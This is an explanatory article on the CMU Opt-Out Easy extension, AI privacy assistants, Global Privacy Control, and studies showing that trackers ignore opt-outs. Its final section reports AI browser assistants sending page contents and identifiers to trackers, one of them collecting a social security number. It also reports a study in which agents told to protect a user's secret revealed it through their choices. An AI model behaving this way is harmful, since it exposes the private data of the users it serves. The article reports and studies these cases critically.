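The researchers acknowledge that their extension can't fix this. They suggest software could scan websites for opt-outs and paid workers could then try each one, recording how long it took and whether it worked. Publishing the results might pressure the companies and help regulators set minimum standards. This seems like a good use of the software because it would only need to find enough links for a fair sample, and a missed link wouldn't leave a user without a choice.

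### Release and present status

The team released the extension for Chrome in January 2021, and a Firefox version followed. On January 15, the library news site infoDOCKET relayed Carnegie Mellon's announcement in Price's *New Study, Browser Extension Help Users Understand Opt-Out Options* (2021). Sadeh told Chiavetta that if the extension became popular, the project might get a bigger budget and cover more sites.

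Opt-Out Easy didn't become popular. The Chrome version had 222 users in a March 2025 copy of cmulabs' *Opt-Out Easy* store page and 151 in a copy from May 2026. The Firefox version had 38 users and no reviews in April 2026. The extension may have had more users in 2021. Everyone in the pilot's extension group said they would probably or definitely download it, but their answers clearly didn't predict what the public would do.

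The developers last updated both versions on February 23, 2021, with release 1.0.3. The cmulabs release notes for Firefox mention only a change to the page people see when they first open the extension.

The Chrome version has probably stopped working. Extensions follow a set of technical rules called a manifest, and Google has replaced the second version of these rules with a third. Google disabled all extensions built on the old rules in July 2025, according to its *Manifest V2 support timeline*, and removed the last ones from its store on August 31, 2026, as scheduled (Payne, *Manifest V2 is officially dead*, 2026). Developers could still publish new extensions under the old rules until January 2022, and the Chrome version was last updated in February 2021, so it very likely uses them, though the store page doesn't give the manifest version. If it does, some of the 151 users in May 2026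 had an extension that their browser would no longer run.

Google's change doesn't affect Firefox, but the Firefox version also needs the team's server to supply the links. No public information shows whether the server still responds or when it last scanned policies. If the monthly scans stopped years ago, even a working server would give people outdated links.

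## Sadeh's case for AI privacy assistants, and the evidence against relying on opt-outs

Opt-Out Easy is a simple privacy assistant, meaning software that helps a person understand, make or carry out privacy decisions. It hasn't been updated since 2021, but Sadeh now makes a much broader case for such software, claiming that people can't have adequate privacy without AI.

### From hidden choices to software that decides

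Sadeh's argument starts with companies' incentives. In early 2021, Sadeh told the IAPP that companies under opt-in rules display the choice prominently because they need people to agree. Under opt-out rules, they lack "much pressure or incentive to make those choices visible" (quoted by Chiavetta). This fits what Habib and colleagues found when they looked for the choices by hand.

In *No Privacy without AI*, Sadeh argues that "no human, unaided, can understand, monitor, or manage" today's data practices. The column appeared in Communications of the ACM on April 13, 2026, according to ExpertFile's *Norman Sadeh* page. Sadeh grants that many fears about AI and privacy are justified, but calls AI "indispensable" for managing privacy. In an undated talk abstract, *Privacy in the Age of AI and the Internet of Things*, Sadeh also criticises European and Californian privacy law for its "highly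 unrealistic expectations about what people can and will do".

It's hard to dispute that people can do only so much to protect their privacy without help. Sun, Zhou and Jiang cite a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 201 hours a year, or 33 minutes a day, not counting the time spent opting out.

But it doesn't follow that the help has to come from AI. A law could ban a practice, or a browser could send the same refusal to every site. Sadeh's conclusion also depends on the claim that such measures won't be enough.

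Sadeh's research also points to a later step, in which software learns a person's preferences and applies them. The best example is a privacy assistant for Android phones that Bin Liu, Sadeh and colleagues described in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016). Android users had to decide which apps could see their location, contacts and other data, and this required far more decisions than most people would make carefully. The assistant asked users a few questions, used the answers to match them to a group with similar preferences, and recommended settings for their apps.

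In a field study with 72 people, users accepted 78.7% of the recommendations. That alone is weak evidence, since people often accept whatever suggestions they are shown. But the app also sent daily reminders to review their settings, and users changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted. This makes it more likely that the recommendations matched what they wanted.

Opt-Out Easy did not take this step. It shows every visitor to a site the same list and leaves all the decisions and clicks to them. In the pilot study, tasks took about 46 seconds on average with the extension. At that speed, opting out once on each of 100 websites would take about an hour and a quarter.

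Phone permissions are also an easier problem than website opt-outs. If someone denies an app access to their location, the phone's operating system withholds it. A website opt-out is a request, and the company decides whether to honor it.

### How far newer assistants go

Privy, the browser assistant by Sun, Cao and colleagues, completed nearly all the tasks in its technical test, including all 13 opt-outs, which took an average of 2.4 steps. It partially failed two tasks. On Facebook, it cycled between two menus without finding the option to delete data, and on Netflix, it repeatedly suggested a link back to the home page.

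An evaluator carried out those tasks by following Privy's instructions. The 15 people in the user study did different tasks, in sessions of about 40 minutes. They first tried a task without help, such as getting a copy of their data from YouTube. Those who failed had very different levels of privacy knowledge, and one had formal training. With Privy, everyone completed at least one task. Everyone used Privy second, after a short introduction, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

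Sun, Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether people kept using Privy or whether companies complied with the requests. Four participants themselves raised the question of whether companies would comply. When the researchers told one of them that the law required companies to comply, the participant replied, "Yeah, I know, but who's going to do that?"

Privy also leaves the decisions to the user. One participant liked this because they would know where to go next time without the assistant. So some people may not want the fully automatic version, even if it would save them more time.

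Other assistants help people understand policies. Sun, Zhou and Jiang randomly assigned 100 people to read a privacy policy themselves or to use an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

| Measure | Reading the policy | Using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Time | 15.8 min | 5.5 min |
| Difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

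The gain in understanding is large, though it was measured with three multiple-choice questions. The study didn't measure whether anyone opted out or would keep using the agent. The rise in trust could even be a problem. Sun, Zhou and Jiang warn that language models sometimes make things up, but didn't test whether users would notice.

The comparison is also a little artificial, because few people would spend 16 minutes on a privacy policy. If the agent cut McDonald and Cranor's 201 hours a year in the same proportion, about 70 would remain. Faster reading won't make privacy manageable for someone who uses hundreds of sites, so Sadeh's argument depends on software that also makes some of the decisions.

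*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) describes a test that recorded people's privacy preferences and then compared them with the choices they made. People with the assistant avoided agreeing to practices that conflicted with their preferences more often than people without it, and took about as long.

### A signal that needs no search

Global Privacy Control (GPC) could make much of this software unnecessary. It's a setting in a browser or browser extension that adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request for a web page, to signal that the user opts out of the sale or sharing of their data. It works without anyone having to read a policy or find a link, and without a classifier that could make mistakes.

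In California, businesses that sell or share personal data must treat the GPC signal as a valid opt-out, and about a dozen US states have similar rules. California fined Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 in cases that involved ignoring GPC signals, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

Browsers have been the main obstacle. Firefox has a GPC setting, but Chrome and Safari lacked one in spring 2026, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. Chrome users can install an extension, but they have to know that GPC exists. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to include an easy-to-find opt-out setting from January 1, 2027. People will still have to turn it on, but only once per browser.

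GPC covers only some of the choices in a privacy policy. It doesn't delete data, stop a company from using data for its own purposes, or end marketing emails. People easily confuse these choices, and Privy includes a note that opting out of data sales won't unsubscribe them from emails.

The scan of 7,000 sites gives a rough idea of how many links GPC could replace. About 61% of the categorised links were about targeted advertising and sharing with third parties. Many of those choices overlap with GPC, as do some of the choices about cookies and analytics, but the 10% of links about emails and other communication don't. GPC would therefore replace many of the links Opt-Out Easy finds, but only where companies have to obey it.

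In the 2021 IAPP interview, Sadeh called for a standardized interface through which websites would present their choices to software. With GPC, the browser sends one fixed request to every site. Under Sadeh's proposal, each site would instead supply a list of its choices, which could include choices about emails and deletion, and a browser extension could show them without interpreting any text. Sadeh said this would make Opt-Out Easy 100% accurate and planned to lobby for it.

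This proposal weakens the case for AI that reads privacy policies, since the AI is needed mainly because no rule requires websites to list their privacy choices in machine-readable form. Websites have resisted machine-readable policies before, so such a rule may never be adopted. If it were, an assistant could still help people decide which of the listed choices to use.

### Opt-outs that don't stop the tracking

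Even if an assistant finds the right link and the user clicks it, the company may keep collecting the same data. Bui, Tang and Shin tested whether opt-outs work in *Do Opt-Outs Really Opt Me Out?* (2022), using a program called OptOutCheck. They studied trackers, which are companies that collect data about people across many websites, usually by storing an identifying cookie in the browser.

The program looked for an opt-out button on a tracker's own site, clicked it, and checked that the browser had stored a cookie recording the choice. It then visited other websites where the tracker operates, recorded the data the browser sent to the tracker, and compared that data with what the tracker had promised in its privacy policy.

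Of 2,981 trackers, the program found 165 with working opt-out buttons and English-language pages. It found a promise it could test for only 42 of these, and 11 of the 42 (26%) kept collecting data in ways that contradicted their policies. The researchers also checked by hand 61 trackers that had promised to stop tracking or collecting data, and 16 of them (also 26%) broke the promise.

Many of the other trackers had promised less. Some said only that they would stop showing targeted ads, so they could keep collecting data without breaking that promise. Someone who opts out of such a tracker may get much less privacy than they expect, even if the opt-out works as described.

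Criteo, an advertising company present on 21% of the 10,000 most popular sites, said its opt-out would delete the cookies that let it recognise a browser. After the researchers opted out, a cookie with a unique ID remained. Another company, Underdog Media, stored an opt-out cookie with the value "Thank_You" but kept another cookie containing the browser's IP address and city.

Bui and colleagues think some of these failures may be bugs, since all 11 trackers recorded the opt-out. They notified ten of the trackers, and one, Taboola, replied and fixed the problem. The study covered only cookies, so it would miss trackers that recognise a browser in other ways. It also couldn't show what the companies did with the data on their own servers.

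The record for GPC looks worse. In March 2026, the privacy analysis company webXray tested 7,587 websites popular in California, loading each with and without the signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). webXray used a home internet address in California so that sites would treat the visitor as a Californian, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. Advertising cookies appeared on 55% of the sites despite the opt-out.

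The Record reports that the audit found 194 advertising services that ignored the signal. Microsoft's failure rate was 50%, Meta's 69% and Google's 86%, according to Pixel Envy, though MLex puts Google's at 87%. The audit also covered cookie banners from three suppliers certified by Google, where tracking continued in 77% to 91% of cases after visitors declined it.

All three companies disputed the research, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. Google said the research rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how its product works. The companies may be right about the law, which restricts the sale and sharing of data but doesn't ban every cookie. A cookie that appears after an opt-out suggests a violation, but proving one would require knowing what the company did with the data. webXray also has a commercial interest in privacy audits,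 and its head is a former Google privacy engineer, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). Still, lawful cookies seem unlikely to explain failure rates this high.

These findings show that locating an opt-out is only part of the problem, whether it is a link or a signal, so they aren't evidence that GPC is a worse way to opt out than Opt-Out Easy. AI could help check whether trackers keep their promises. OptOutCheck already uses language-processing software to read those promises, and a regulator could run something similar every month. A privacy assistant could also compare the cookies in a user's browser before and after an opt-out, which neither Opt-Out Easy nor Privy does.

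Software can also block tracking cookies without the company's cooperation, much as a phone can block access to location data. But blocking doesn't affect data that a company already has or collects through someone's account.

### Whether people should have to manage their own privacy

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog object to the idea of protecting privacy through individual choices. In a 2013 article on what he called privacy self-management, Solove argued that people deal with too many companies to manage each one. He also argued that people can't judge the risk of disclosing a piece of data, because the harm may come years later, when someone combines that data with other data.

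Solove and Hartzog went further in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (2024), arguing that people given control over their data will often give it up, even without manipulative design, and then blame themselves when something goes wrong. They want the law to limit what companies may do with data, whatever individuals agree to.

Sadeh and these critics agree that current laws require too much of people. An AI assistant is a good answer to the first of Solove's problems, since software can deal with hundreds of companies as easily as with one. It helps much less with the second, because a company's policy doesn't show what other data a future buyer will combine with the person's, and the assistant can only choose among the options the company offers. If a site has no opt-out from a harmful practice, the assistant can only advise the person to leave.

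The obvious reply is that people need help now, and legal limits may take years or never come. People could also use assistants while lawmakers restrict the worst practices. But assistants protect only the people who install them. Opt-Out Easy had fewer than 200 known users in 2026, while a limit on data collection would protect everyone it covers, including people who have never thought about privacy. This seriously weakens the claim that AI is indispensable, though not the more modest claim that it's useful.

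### What the assistant learns about its user

An assistant that monitors someone's browsing can itself be a privacy risk. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues recorded the data sent out by nine AI browser assistants. These were general-purpose tools for tasks such as summarising pages and answering questions, not privacy assistants. Most relied on the companies' servers, and they often sent the full content of the page the user was viewing. Some also shared identifiers and the user's questions with outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

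The worst case was Merlin, which collected a social security number that a researcher had typed into a form on the IRS website, according to UC Davis' article about the study. Several assistants also inferred users' traits, such as age, income and interests, and used them to tailor their answers.

Not all of the nine behaved this way. Perplexity's server fetched its own copy of each page without being logged in as the user, so it couldn't access private pages such as medical records. An assistant that only reads public privacy policies could work the same way. The only information Opt-Out Easy needed was which site the user was visiting.

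Data is harder to protect when an assistant also guides people through their account settings. Privy reads the structure of the page on the user's screen to find the right buttons, and by default it uses Google's Gemini model. Sun, Cao and colleagues say that Privy collects no user data, but some of the page's content presumably goes to Google. Running the model on the user's own computer would avoid this.

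An assistant can reveal someone's preferences by acting on them, even if it never sends them to anyone. *AgentTell* (2026) tested AI agents that knew something private about the user and had instructions to protect the user's privacy. The agents had to choose among several options, including one that matched the secret and a more general one that would also have completed the task. They picked the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They picked the general option 31.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% when they knew no secret.

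The test didn't involve privacy settings, but the same thing could happen there. If an assistant opts someone out of data sharing only on sites about a particular illness, those sites could learn something from the pattern. Opting out everywhere would reveal much less, which is an advantage of a uniform signal like GPC over an assistant that tailors each decision.
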